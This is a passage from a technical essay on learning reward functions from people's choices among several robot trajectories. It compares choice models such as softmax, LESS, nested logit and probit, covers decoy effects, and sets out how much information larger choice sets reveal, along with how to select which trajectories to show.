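$$P(\xi_k \mid Q, w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi_k))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} s(\xi_k, \xi_j)}, \qquad s(\xi_k, \xi_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \Phi(\xi_k) - \Phi(\xi_j) \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

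The similarity $s$ is 1 for identical feature vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls. If A and A′ are practically identical and C is far from both, the sums are 2, 2 and 1, so the model predicts 25% for A, 25% for A′ and 50% for C. If the similarity between A and A′ is only 0.5, it predicts 29%, 29% and 43%. When no two trajectories are alike, the model reduces to softmax.

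An online experiment tested the model on 80 people, using what amounts to a best-of-many choice query. Each person saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose one path from start to goal. One group saw a path to the left of the obstacle, an equally long path to the right, and a bad path through the obstacle that served as an attention check; 47.5% of this group went left. The other group saw the same paths plus two more on the right, also equally long. Based on the first group's choices, the softmax model predicts that the share going left falls to 23%, while LESS predicts no change. The actual share was 41%, which differs significantly from the softmax prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4).

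This is direct evidence against softmax with trajectories, but it is limited. Only 37 people in the second group passed the attention check, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, and the softmax prediction falls just outside it. People also favoured one of the three paths on the right, which neither model predicts. Because each person chose only once, a crowd in which about half always go left and half always go right would give much the same result. The study therefore doesn't show whether one person's repeated choices shift in this way, which is the relevant question when learning a reward function from a single user.

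The paper's other experiments concern demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand through three tasks, and the researchers checked how much the inferred belief changed when they compared each demonstration with a different random sample of alternatives. When the task was to keep a coffee mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent beliefs than softmax with samples of up to 100 alternatives, but the advantage disappeared with 300. When Bobu and colleagues pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, softmax was more consistent than LESS. A best-of-many choice query doesn't need such samples, because the learner knows all $K$ options.

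LESS has a flaw that matters more for queries. Suppose the person still likes A and C equally, but A′ is slightly worse than A, and she is careful enough to pick A over A′ 95% of the time. Adding A′ should then change very little, and the plain softmax model correctly predicts that she picks C 49% of the time. LESS predicts 66% because it cuts the weight of A almost in half for resembling A′, even though A′ takes almost no picks away from A.

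Economists have older models that avoid this. Nested logit puts similar options into a group, and the group competes with the rest. With A and A′ in one group,

$$P(\text{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\text{C})}}{e^{\beta R(\text{C})} + \left(e^{\beta R(\text{A})/\lambda} + e^{\beta R(\text{A}')/\lambda}\right)^{\lambda}}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the softmax model. With equal rewards, the predicted share for C is one third at $\lambda = 1$, 41% at $\lambda = 0.5$, and close to one half when $\lambda$ is near 0. For the careful person, C's predicted share stays between 49% and 50% for every $\lambda$. Someone has to sort the trajectories into groups, though, and a gradual range of speeds has no natural boundaries.

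The multinomial probit model doesn't require sorting the options into groups. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, proposed a version with correlated noise because they considered the independence property quite unrealistic in many choice situations. If the noise on A and A′ has a correlation of 0.9 and all three rewards are equal, the model predicts that the person picks C 45% of the time. The correlation can decrease gradually as trajectories become less alike, so the model suits robot trajectories better than nested logit does. However, it requires the integrals described earlier, which take more computation.

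All three models need a measure of how similar the trajectories look to the person, and distance between feature vectors may be a poor one. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show people three trajectories and ask which two are most similar. The answers could supply the measure, but the learner would then need extra questions to interpret choices from larger sets, which were meant to reduce the number of questions.

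### Decoys, compromises and order

Adding a slightly worse near-copy of A sometimes seems to make people more likely to choose A, which is called the attraction effect. Similarity corrections assume the opposite, that a near-copy takes picks away from A. For example, the learner might add a decoy trajectory in which the robot speeds up a little less than in A and passes slightly closer to people. Someone who likes speed and distance from people finds the decoy worse than A on both counts, but it still beats C on speed. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines the effect more strictly, requiring that the decoy reverse which of the two original options people choose more often.

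Huber, Payne and Puto reported the effect in 1982, with choices among products such as cars and restaurants. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) explains that no model in which people pick the option with the highest noisy value can reproduce the effect, because adding an option in such a model never raises the probability of choosing another. This rules out softmax, nested logit and correlated probit. LESS can predict an increase, but for the wrong option, since adding a slightly worse copy of A makes it predict more picks for C.

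A learner could in principle estimate these effects from data. *DeepHalo* (2026) presents a choice model that adjusts each option's value by adding terms that depend on which other options are present. These terms are positive for a decoy and negative for a competing near-copy. In its general form, the model has 32 terms for a fixed set of four options, counting each option's own value. A robot that shows new trajectories every time would have to predict the terms from features, and a few dozen answers from one user are unlikely to be enough to learn to do this.

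In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one. Simonson and Tversky reported in 1992 that 106 people split evenly between a camera at $170 and a better one at $240. When another 115 people could also choose a still better camera at $470, 57% chose the middle one and only 22% the cheapest. Under softmax, the odds between the first two cameras should have stayed even. The same effect could occur when a robot query shows a slow, a medium and a fast trajectory, and the learned reward might then favor medium speed when the person was only avoiding extremes.

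The attraction effect has been hard to reproduce outside its original setting. In 2014, Yang and Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts to produce it succeeded. Frederick, Lee and Baskin found in the same year that it largely disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products instead of reading numbers. The effect is therefore probably a bigger concern for the road study, where people chose from numbers, than for queries with videos, which have no table of numbers to compare. A decoy can shift choices among the other options even if nobody picks it.

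Order also matters when people see options one after another. Mantonakis and colleagues had people taste two to five samples of wine and name their favourite. All the samples in a sequence were the same wine, yet people favoured the first, and in longer sequences people who knew about wine also favoured the last. Watching five robot videos is a similar task, but these experiments tested consumer choices, so the effects could differ for trajectories.

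A designer can handle order bias by shuffling the videos, so that the bias adds noise without consistently favouring one behaviour. Decoys are harder to exclude, because to know that one trajectory is worse than another on every feature, the designer must know whether the person prefers more or less of each feature. That is a reasonable assumption for price and delay, but the learner has yet to learn whether this person wants the robot closer or further away.

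### Options the person did or did not consider

The learner's formula sums over a set of options that may differ from the set the person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

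They simulated this in four grid worlds where a robot should avoid lava. Simulated people gave the best demonstration in their own set of options, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. They measured regret, the reward the robot loses because it assumed the wrong set, over 24 random cases for each type of mismatch. When the person lacked the best option and also had options the robot didn't know about, mean regret was 2.06. A few cases account for most of it, since the worst was 24.7 and the median was zero. In these cases the person picked the least bad of her options, which happened to be the worst option in the robot's set, so the robot inferred the opposite of what she wanted.

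The designer's reply is much stronger here, because in a best-of-many choice query the learner knows exactly which videos it showed. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) distinguishes sets of options that the person explicitly sees, as in a comparison, from implicit sets that the learner has to guess, such as all the demonstrations she could have given. The person can still overlook or forget a video, but the learner's set then still contains every video she considered, so the worst type of mismatch cannot occur. As long as she considered at least two videos and picked the best of them, her choice is better than at least one other video in the learner's set.

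In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, mean regret was 0.23 when the person's smaller set lacked the best option and slightly negative (−0.04) when it included that option. The simulated people gave demonstrations and never erred, so these numbers may not carry over to queries, but it probably still matters whether the best option is missing. If a person forgets the best video, the learner treats it as rejected, whereas forgetting a mediocre one does little harm. Forgetting should be less of a problem with pairs, because the person has only one other video to remember.

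Even when the set is controlled, other options a person has in mind can also influence their choice. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* describes a phantom attraction effect, in which a decoy that people can see but cannot choose draws them towards the option that beats it. A trajectory from the previous question might influence the next choice in the same way.

### What the person expects to happen next

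A video of a robot usually stops before the task is over, so people may judge it by what they think would happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example from chess. Someone who only wants to win will often choose a clip in which the opponent loses the queen, because she expects that to lead to a win. A learner that counts only the rewards within the clip will infer that she values capturing queens for its own sake.

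They propose scoring each clip by its bootstrapped return, which adds the future reward $V(s_T)$ that the person expects from the final state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The learner estimates both $r$ and $V$ from the person's choices. Her expectations can be wrong, because the learner attributes them to $V$ and uses $r$ only for what she wants. The researchers simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 pairwise comparisons of very short trajectories to get close, far more than any robot owner would answer.

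Learning was faster when both trajectories in a pair ended in the same state. The expected future is then the same for both and cancels out, so the choice depends only on what happened in the clip. This also works for larger sets under softmax, but all $K$ trajectories must end in the same state, which limits what the learner can show. For example, in clips of equal length, a robot that crosses the room faster will be further along when the clip ends. The designer can let each clip run until the robot arrives, but then the clips of slower robots take longer to watch.

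## How much a choice among K trajectories reveals

The first premise of the argument for larger sets is the mathematical claim that a choice among more options carries more information. Assuming that the softmax model is exactly right excludes the failures above and isolates what a larger set adds. Under this assumption, the benefit depends heavily on how reliably the person chooses, and an extra option can even make the answer less informative.

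### Two kinds of uncertainty

Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief:

$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(b) - \sum_{q \in Q} P(q \mid Q)\, H(b^{q})$$

Here $b^{q}$ is the belief after the answer $q$, and $P(q \mid Q) = \sum_w b(w)\, P(q \mid Q, w)$ is the probability the learner assigns to that answer before asking.

In the robot example with $\beta = 1$, if the person picks A from all four trajectories, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.68. It falls by the same amount if they pick any other trajectory, so the question's information gain is 0.32 bits, compared with 2 bits for a person who never errs.

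This calculation needs a separate updated belief for every possible answer. A second form of the same quantity avoids that and is also easier to interpret. To derive it, write the fall in entropy as an average of log ratios:

$$I(w; q \mid Q) = \sum_{w} \sum_{q \in Q} b(w)\, P(q \mid Q, w)\, \log_2 \frac{b^{q}(w)}{b(w)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio $b^{q}(w)/b(w)$ equals $P(q \mid Q, w)/P(q \mid Q)$. Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

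$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(q \mid Q, w)\big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the learner's prediction of the answer. The second is the entropy that would remain in the answer if the learner already knew the weights, averaged over the learner's belief about them. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) takes the same step for pairwise comparisons and justifies it by the symmetry of mutual information, which means that learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the weights by as much, on average, as learning the weights would reduce uncertainty about the answer.

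Bıyık and colleagues describe the two terms as the robot's uncertainty and the human's uncertainty. A good question is easy for the person to answer, but the learner can't predict the answer. In the earlier example of a car merging at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, both terms are close to a full bit, so the question yields almost no information. If all the trajectories in a set are identical, the two terms are equal and the information gain is exactly zero.

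When the weights are continuous, the learner can't sum over all of them. Bıyık and colleagues draw a set $\Omega$ of $M$ weight vectors from the belief and use the approximation

$$I(w; q \mid Q) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{q \in Q} \sum_{w \in \Omega} P(q \mid Q, w)\, \log_2 \frac{M\, P(q \mid Q, w)}{\sum_{w' \in \Omega} P(q \mid Q, w')}$$

This requires only the probability of choosing each option under each sampled weight vector, which is $K \times M$ numbers for each set the learner considers.

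### The ceiling

The information gain of a best-of-many choice query is the entropy of the answer minus the person's own uncertainty about which option to pick. That uncertainty can't be negative, and an answer with $K$ possible values has an entropy of at most $\log_2 K$ bits, so the gain is at most 1 bit for two options, 1.58 for three, 2 for four and 3 for eight.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves the same bound for a person picking one of several training runs of a language model. It also notes that the bound limits the information in the choice, not the resulting improvement, since one bit can be enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. Similarly, one bit about whether a person wants a robot closer or further away may matter more than three bits about the exact speed she likes.

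A query reaches the ceiling only if the learner considers all $K$ answers equally likely and a person with any given weights would always give the same answer. The first condition becomes harder to meet as $K$ grows, because the learner has to find $K$ trajectories that divide its belief into equal parts. If the number of possible users is finite, a query also can't yield more information than the entropy of the learner's current belief, whatever trajectories it offers. That entropy is 2 bits in the robot example, so a fifth option can't raise the maximum.

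The ceiling of $\log_2 K$ bits also grows slowly, because each extra bit requires twice as many options. Showing a person eight trajectories instead of four raises the ceiling by only one bit, although a choice between just two trajectories can reveal a whole bit. If effort is proportional to the number of trajectories she watches, the maximum information per unit of effort is proportional to $\log_2 K / K$. This ratio is 0.50 bits per trajectory for two options, 0.53 for three, 0.50 for four and 0.375 for eight. The function $\ln x / x$ peaks at $x = e \approx 2.72$, and three is the best whole number.

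Even with a perfect respondent and perfectly chosen trajectories, the information per trajectory hardly changes from two options to four, then falls as more are added. In this ideal case, the advantage of a larger set is that it requires fewer questions, which saves time when each question is slow to compute.

### How an answer divides the weight space

If the reward is linear and the person never errs, she prefers $\xi_1$ to $\xi_2$ exactly when $w \cdot (\Phi(\xi_1) - \Phi(\xi_2)) > 0$. The weight vectors that make the two equally good form a flat boundary through the origin, which is a line with two features and a plane with three. The learner can infer from her answer which side of this boundary her weights lie on.

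If she picks $\xi_k$ from a larger set, it must beat each of the $K - 1$ others, so her weights lie in the region

$$C_k = \{\, w : w \cdot (\Phi(\xi_k) - \Phi(\xi_j)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } j \,\}$$

This region is a cone, because multiplying $w$ by a positive number doesn't change which trajectory is best. The query divides the weight space into at most $K$ cones. When the learner shows A, B, C and D, the cone for A contains every $w = (w_1, w_2)$ with $|w_2| \le w_1$. This is a quarter of the plane, centred on the weights of the user who values only speed. If the learner considers all directions equally likely, each cone has probability one quarter and the answer gives the learner 2 bits of information.

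Market researchers use the same picture in conjoint analysis, which infers how much buyers value each feature of a product from their choices. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) describes the questions and answers as defining a polyhedron of weights consistent with the answers so far. The next question should shrink this polyhedron as much as possible. The approach is practical with more than two options. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester) reports an application to the design of executive education programmes, in which 354 people answered online questions that each offered four programmes.

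The number of cones can be smaller than $K$, because some trajectories can never be the best. Suppose the feature vector of a trajectory is a weighted average of the others, $\Phi(\xi) = \sum_j \lambda_j \Phi(\xi_j)$, where the $\lambda_j$ are non-negative and add up to one. Its reward is then the same weighted average of their rewards, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Only a trajectory at a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the feature vectors, can be strictly better than the rest for some $w$.

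The four trajectories in the robot example are the corners of a diamond. The learner might add a fifth in which the robot goes slightly faster and keeps slightly more distance. If its feature vector is (0.4, 0.4), it lies inside the diamond, and no one who chooses without error will pick it, even if they value speed and distance equally. If it is (0.6, 0.6), it becomes a fifth corner, but it is best only for people whose weights on speed and distance are fairly similar, about 6% of all weight directions. Adding this fifth corner raises the expected information from 2 to 2.21 bits, while the ceiling for five options is 2.32.

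With a single feature, the convex hull is a line segment with two ends. If only the robot's speed varies, anyone who likes speed picks the fastest trajectory and anyone who dislikes it picks the slowest, so the answer gives at most 1 bit of information no matter how many speeds the learner shows.

That conclusion follows from the assumption that the reward function is linear, which real preferences often violate. Many people would like a robot to move at a medium speed, for example. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot playing a form of mini-golf with eight targets. The speed and angle of the shot determine where the ball goes, but a linear function of speed and angle can't represent every possible ranking of the targets. The designer would have to add features, such as the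 distance to each target, or use a nonlinear reward function. With either change, a shot at a medium angle can be the best one, and a third option can be informative. However, the paper uses only pairwise questions, so it doesn't measure how much a third option would add.

### A larger set can hide a preference

A pick from a large set places the person's weights in one cone but doesn't reveal where in the cone they are. For example, a person with weights (1, 0.5) mainly wants speed but also likes the robot to keep its distance. If she never errs, she always picks A from A, B, C and D, so showing her the same four again yields no information. Asking her to compare C and D would yield information, because she can choose between them only on distance. If the learner still considers all directions within the cone for A equally likely, this comparison yields a full bit.

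The smaller set is more informative here because it omits the option she likes best. A best-of-many choice doesn't reveal how the losing trajectories compare, and once the learner knows the winner, that comparison may be all that is left to learn.

*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines which sets of trajectories make each of the two terms of information gain favourable. It studies ranking queries, but much of the argument also applies to best-of-many choices. The learner is most uncertain about the answer when its current estimate of the weights gives all $K$ trajectories the same reward, that is, when the differences between their feature vectors are at right angles to the estimated weights. The person is least uncertain when the trajectories are far apart in the feature space, so that her real weights give them clearly different rewards. For someone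 who seems to care mostly about speed, the learner should therefore show trajectories with equal speed and very different distances.

Dennler and colleagues conclude that the pairwise distances should all be large. This is right for rankings, where any two similar trajectories are hard to put in order. It is stricter than necessary for a best-of-many choice, where the person only needs one trajectory to stand out, however similar the bad ones are to each other.

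They also point out that as the estimate approaches the person's true weights, the trajectories most informative under this rule become equally good to her as well. In their setting, these trajectories all have a reward near zero, so she keeps seeing mediocre behaviour and may think the robot is learning nothing.

### What errors do to the robot example

The following figures come from applying the softmax model to the invented robot example, not from an experiment. In them, the logistic function $s(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of picking the better of two trajectories whose scaled rewards differ by $x$. The binary entropy

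$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

measures how uncertain an answer is when one of two outcomes has probability $p$. It is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and zero when the outcome is certain. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which learns what vibrations people like to feel, computes the information gain of a pair from the same function, but with normal noise.

Start with the pair A and C. Two kinds of user prefer A and two prefer C, so the learner's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. For every user the rewards differ by exactly 1, so each has the uncertainty $h(s(\beta))$. The information gain is

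$$I_{AC} = 1 - h(s(\beta))$$

The pair A and B works differently. The two kinds of user who care about speed see a difference of 2 and answer more reliably, but the two who care about distance see no difference and toss a coin, which contributes a full bit of uncertainty each. The average gives

$$I_{AB} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\, h(s(2\beta)) - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - h(s(2\beta))\big)$$

With all four options, the exponentials for the speed user are $e^{\beta}$, $e^{-\beta}$, 1 and 1, which add up to $(e^{\beta/2} + e^{-\beta/2})^2$. She therefore picks A with probability $s(\beta)^2$, B with probability $(1 - s(\beta))^2$, and C and D with probability $s(\beta)(1 - s(\beta))$ each. These are the probabilities of two independent yes-or-no answers that are each right with probability $s(\beta)$, so her uncertainty is $2h(s(\beta))$. The learner considers all four picks equally likely,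 which makes its uncertainty 2 bits, and

$$I_{ABCD} = 2\big(1 - h(s(\beta))\big)$$

No formula for three options is as simple, but the two-term form gives the numbers. By symmetry, the result is the same whichever trajectory the learner leaves out.

| $\beta$ | Pair A and C | Pair A and B | Three options | All four | All four compared with the best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.087 | 1.1 times |
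| 1 | 0.160 | 0.236 | 0.263 | 0.320 | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 0.473 | 0.435 | 0.694 | 0.946 | 2 times |
| No errors | 1 | 0.5 | 1.31 | 2 | 2 times |

All amounts are in bits. The ceiling is twice as high for four options as for two. When the speed user is fairly reliable ($\beta = 2$), she picks A from the four 78% of the time, and the four options yield exactly twice the information of the best pair, the same ratio as the ceilings. When she is less reliable ($\beta = 0.5$), she picks A only 39% of the time, and the four options yield 9% more than the best pair. She watches four trajectories instead of two, so the four-option question yields as much information per trajectory as the pair at $\beta = 2$ and little more than half as much at $\beta = 0.5$.

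The best pair also depends on how reliably people choose. Below a $\beta$ of about 1.8, A and B are the better pair to compare. Half the users have no preference between them, but the other half see a difference large enough to answer well. For more reliable people, A and C are the better pair.

At $\beta = 0.5$, adding trajectory C to a choice between A and B lowers the information gain from 0.080 to 0.076 bits. C adds some new information because it involves distance, but it also takes picks away from A and B, which were more informative.

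The effect is larger when the new option falls between the old ones. Suppose only speed varies, the person is equally likely to like or dislike it, and $\beta = 1$. A choice between the faster and the slower robot gives 0.473 bits. If the learner also shows the default speed, which is between the two, the person picks it 24% of the time whether she likes or dislikes speed, so those answers reveal nothing. The other 76% are as informative as before, because the softmax model leaves the odds between the two original options unchanged. The information gain therefore drops to 0.357 bits. Picks of the middle option could be useful if the learner also wanted to know how strong the preference was, since people with weak preferences pick it more often.

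Premise 1 is therefore false as a general statement about sets, at least for people who make mistakes. The maximum amount a choice can reveal rises with the size of the set, and a learner that can choose freely from many varied trajectories will often find an extra one worth showing. But the learner has to check whether the extra trajectory helps, because adding an option doesn't guarantee that the choice will reveal more.

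### The limit of very unreliable answers

When $\beta$ is small, a simple formula shows what matters. The exponential $e^{\beta R}$ is then close to $1 + \beta R$, so the softmax probabilities are nearly equal:

$$P(\xi_k \mid Q, w) \approx \frac{1}{K}\Big(1 + \beta\big(R(\xi_k) - \bar{R}\big)\Big)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the set. If the belief is centred on zero, so that the person is as likely to have weights $w$ as $-w$, the reward terms cancel when the learner averages over its belief. It predicts a probability of about $1/K$ for every option.

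Information gain is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the learner's prediction, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For probabilities of the form $(1 + \delta_k)/K$ compared with $1/K$, where the $\delta_k$ are small and add up to zero, the divergence is approximately $\frac{1}{2K} \sum_k \delta_k^2$. With $\delta_k = \beta(R(\xi_k) - \bar{R})$ this gives

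$$I(w; q \mid Q) \approx \frac{\beta^2}{2}\; \mathbb{E}_w\!\left[\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(R(\xi_k) - \bar{R}\big)^2\right]$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The expression in brackets is the variance of the reward across the options. The number of options now matters only if a larger set allows a larger variance.

In the robot example, the expected variance is the same for all four trajectories as for A and B alone. Across all four, every user's rewards are 1, −1, 0 and 0 in some order, so the variance is one half. Across A and B, the variance is 1 for the users who care about speed and 0 for the others, which averages to one half. At $\beta = 0.5$ the formula predicts 0.090 bits in both cases, close to the exact values of 0.087 for all four and 0.080 for A and B. With three options the expected variance is four ninths, which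 explains why adding the third trajectory lowered the information.

The same result holds beyond this example. Suppose the belief favours no direction in the weight space, and the learner can show trajectories with any feature vectors of length at most 1. The expected variance of the reward is then proportional to the average squared distance of the feature vectors from their centre. That average can't exceed 1, and two trajectories with opposite feature vectors of length 1 reach it, so no larger set can beat that pair in the limit of very noisy answers.

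The right pair may not exist. For many tasks features can only be zero or positive, such as the time a robot spends in each room, and then no trajectory has the opposite features of another. In a case that favours larger sets, each trajectory has one unit of a different feature and none of the rest, so that the feature vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The average squared distance from the centre is then

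$$1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

which is 0.5 for two options, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Four options are worth one and a half times as much as two, eight are worth 1.75 times as much, and no number of options is worth more than twice as much. A learner that knows its user is unreliable thus has much less reason to show her long lists than the ceiling suggests.

Statisticians who plan surveys have studied this question separately. *The optimal size of choice sets in choice experiments* (2006) derives the best number of options from the information matrix instead of from bits. This matrix describes how precisely a batch of answers determines the weights. When all the weights are close to zero, the information matrix of a softmax choice is $\beta^2$ times the covariance matrix of the feature vectors in the set, so both approaches then favor options whose features are spread out.

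In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much larger sets help over a long series of queries by training a program to tell positive words from negative ones. In each query, a simulated annotator picked the most positive or most negative word from a set and also said whether that word was positive or negative. They based the simulated answers on human ratings, including how much the ratings varied. After 1,000 queries, the mean squared error of the learned weights was about 20% lower with ten words per set than with two.

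That improvement is modest compared with the increase in the maximum information per query. With the label counted as one more bit, a query with two words can reveal at most 2 bits and a query with ten at most 4.3, a difference of 2.3 bits. The program had 301 weights to learn. If its uncertainty shrank at about the same rate in every direction, a 20% lower squared error corresponds to roughly 48 extra bits over the whole series, or 0.05 bits per query. This estimate is crude, since the program surely learned some directions faster than others, but it is so far below 2.3 bits that the maximum is clearly a poor guide to the benefit.

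Martín-Urcelay and colleagues nevertheless found that information gain increased with the size of the set, and they recommend the largest feasible set to minimize the number of questions. This is consistent with the robot example, where a third option did harm, because they could pick from thousands of words, each described by 300 numbers, so there was presumably almost always another word worth adding. They also consider dividing the information by the time an answer takes, which can lead to a different choice.

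### Demonstrations as choices from a very large set

Four options can be better than two, and the largest possible set would contain every trajectory. Nobody could watch them all, but a person demonstrating a task makes a similar choice, picking one trajectory out of all those she could have produced. Jeon and colleagues interpret demonstrations and many other kinds of feedback this way, in a framework they call reward-rational choice.

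Their model has two parts. The first is the set $\mathcal{C}$ of options the person chose from, whether or not anybody listed them for her. The second is a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into a robot trajectory so that the reward function can evaluate it. When each option corresponds to one trajectory, the softmax choice model applies to the rewards $R(\psi(c))$ of all options $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$.

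In a best-of-many choice query, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of $K$ videos, and each option is already a trajectory. When someone switches a robot off, the options are to press the button, which corresponds to a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is, or to leave the robot alone, which corresponds to whatever it was about to do. With only two options, the choice carries at most 1 bit. Someone who corrects a robot arm by pushing it chooses from all the pushes she could have given, which is a much larger set.

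A demonstration can reveal at most about 23 bits if the robot picks one of five actions at each of ten steps, since that is $\log_2$ of the almost 10 million possible action sequences. The real amount is smaller because most of those sequences are not the best under any weights and the person makes mistakes. When answers are noisy, information grows roughly with $\beta^2$. Bıyık and colleagues mostly gave demonstrations a coefficient fifty times smaller than the one for choices, which would make a demonstration about 2,500 times less informative than a choice if the rewards were equally spread out. But possible demonstrations usually differ much more in reward than the few trajectories in a query, which partly offsets this.

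Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. The reward depends on whether the robot crosses the rug, whether it gets the rug dirty and whether it reaches the goal. Suppose a person compares a path over the rug with a path around it and picks the path around. This choice rules out the half of the weight space that favours crossing the rug, but it reveals nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug also rules out weights that make the goal undesirable, because the person could have gone somewhere else. The demonstration reveals more because it is a choice among alternatives that differ in every feature, not just in the features a designer chose to vary between two paths.

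They then measured how quickly each kind of feedback narrows down the weights. The simulated robot moved through eight grids of 25 by 25 coloured cells, four for learning and four for testing, and the reward was a weighted sum of the three colour values. The learner received ten pieces of feedback: only demonstrations, only pairwise comparisons, or whichever of the two was expected to rule out more weights. They averaged the results over 50 true reward functions.

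Demonstrations ruled out many possible weights at first, then almost stopped helping. Comparisons were slower but eventually ruled out more. The learner that could use both left fewer possible weights and lost less reward in the test grids than the learner with only demonstrations, and it needed fewer questions than the learner with only comparisons. Its best strategy was to begin with demonstrations and finish with comparisons, the order Palan and colleagues had chosen by hand.

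The geometry explains at least part of this. A perfect demonstration reveals which trajectory is best, but all the weights in that trajectory's cone would produce the same demonstration. Asking for it again adds nothing, and the learner could ask about only ten start-goal pairs per grid. A comparison can involve any two trajectories, including two that the person would never demonstrate, so its boundary can cut through a cone that no demonstration can divide. For the same reason, comparing C and D can be useful after the person picks A from all four.

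The simulated people in these experiments never made mistakes, and the learner counted the weights that remained possible instead of measuring bits. With real people, the early advantage of demonstrations would depend on how well the person can steer the robot. Jeon and colleagues also tested only the two extremes, pairs and all possible trajectories. If the pattern holds for sets of moderate size, a learner should start with a large $K$ and reduce it as its belief narrows.

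## Selecting the trajectories to show

An extra trajectory can make an answer less informative, so the learner has to compare sets before showing one. It usually uses its current belief about the reward function to score many candidate sets, then shows the one with the highest score. A bad scoring rule can cancel the benefit of a larger set. For example, volume removal, which the first best-of-many systems used, gives its highest possible score to $K$ copies of the same trajectory.

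### One round of selection

The steps are the same for every $K$.

1. The learner draws $M$ weight vectors from its belief. In the DemPref paper, Bıyık and colleagues do this with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk that spends more time at weights with higher probability.
2. For each candidate set, the learner computes how likely a person with each of these weights would be to pick each trajectory.
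3. It combines these $K \times M$ probabilities into one score per set and keeps the set with the highest score.
4. It shows that set, updates its belief after the person's pick, and starts again.

This method is greedy because the learner looks only one question ahead. A question that reveals little now might lead to a more informative one later, but to plan for that, the learner would have to consider every possible sequence of answers. Ten questions with four options each have about a million such sequences, compared with 1,024 for ten questions with two options each. Bıyık and colleagues note that finding the best adaptive sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows an efficient way to do it.

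### Why volume removal can choose identical videos

After an answer, and before the learner rescales its belief, the probabilities add up to less than one. Volume removal treats the missing part as progress. If the person picks $q$, the part that remains is the average probability of $q$ over the sampled weights $\Omega$:

$$\bar{P}(q) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{w \in \Omega} P(q \mid Q, w)$$

The learner expects the answer $q$ with the same probability $\bar{P}(q)$, so the volume it expects to remove is $1 - \sum_q \bar{P}(q)^2$. To maximise this, it chooses the set

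$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q} \sum_{q \in Q} \Big( \sum_{w \in \Omega} P(q \mid Q, w) \Big)^2$$

The $K$ averages add up to one, which means that

$$\sum_{q \in Q} \bar{P}(q)^2 = \frac{1}{K} + \sum_{q \in Q} \Big(\bar{P}(q) - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

The last term cannot be negative, so no set can remove more than $1 - 1/K$. If all $K$ trajectories are identical, the softmax model gives each a probability of $1/K$ whatever the weights are, so the last term is zero and the set reaches this maximum. In their published proof, Bıyık and colleagues square the probabilities before averaging them over the weights. This doesn't match their sampled formula, but the theorem is correct.

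Information gain uses the same probabilities, but its sampled formula takes the logarithm of the ratio $P(q \mid Q, w)/\bar{P}(q)$. When the trajectories are identical, this ratio is always 1, so the information gain is zero. The table compares the two scores in the robot example with $\beta = 1$ and four equally likely kinds of user.

| Set | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
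| A and an exact copy of A | 0.50 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.236 |
| Four copies of A | 0.75 | 0 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.75 | 0.320 |

A learner using volume removal would have no basis for choosing among these pairs. It also couldn't use the score to decide how many trajectories to show, because the maximum score rises with $K$ whatever the set contains, and four copies of A score higher than any pair.

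### Why information gain favours easy questions

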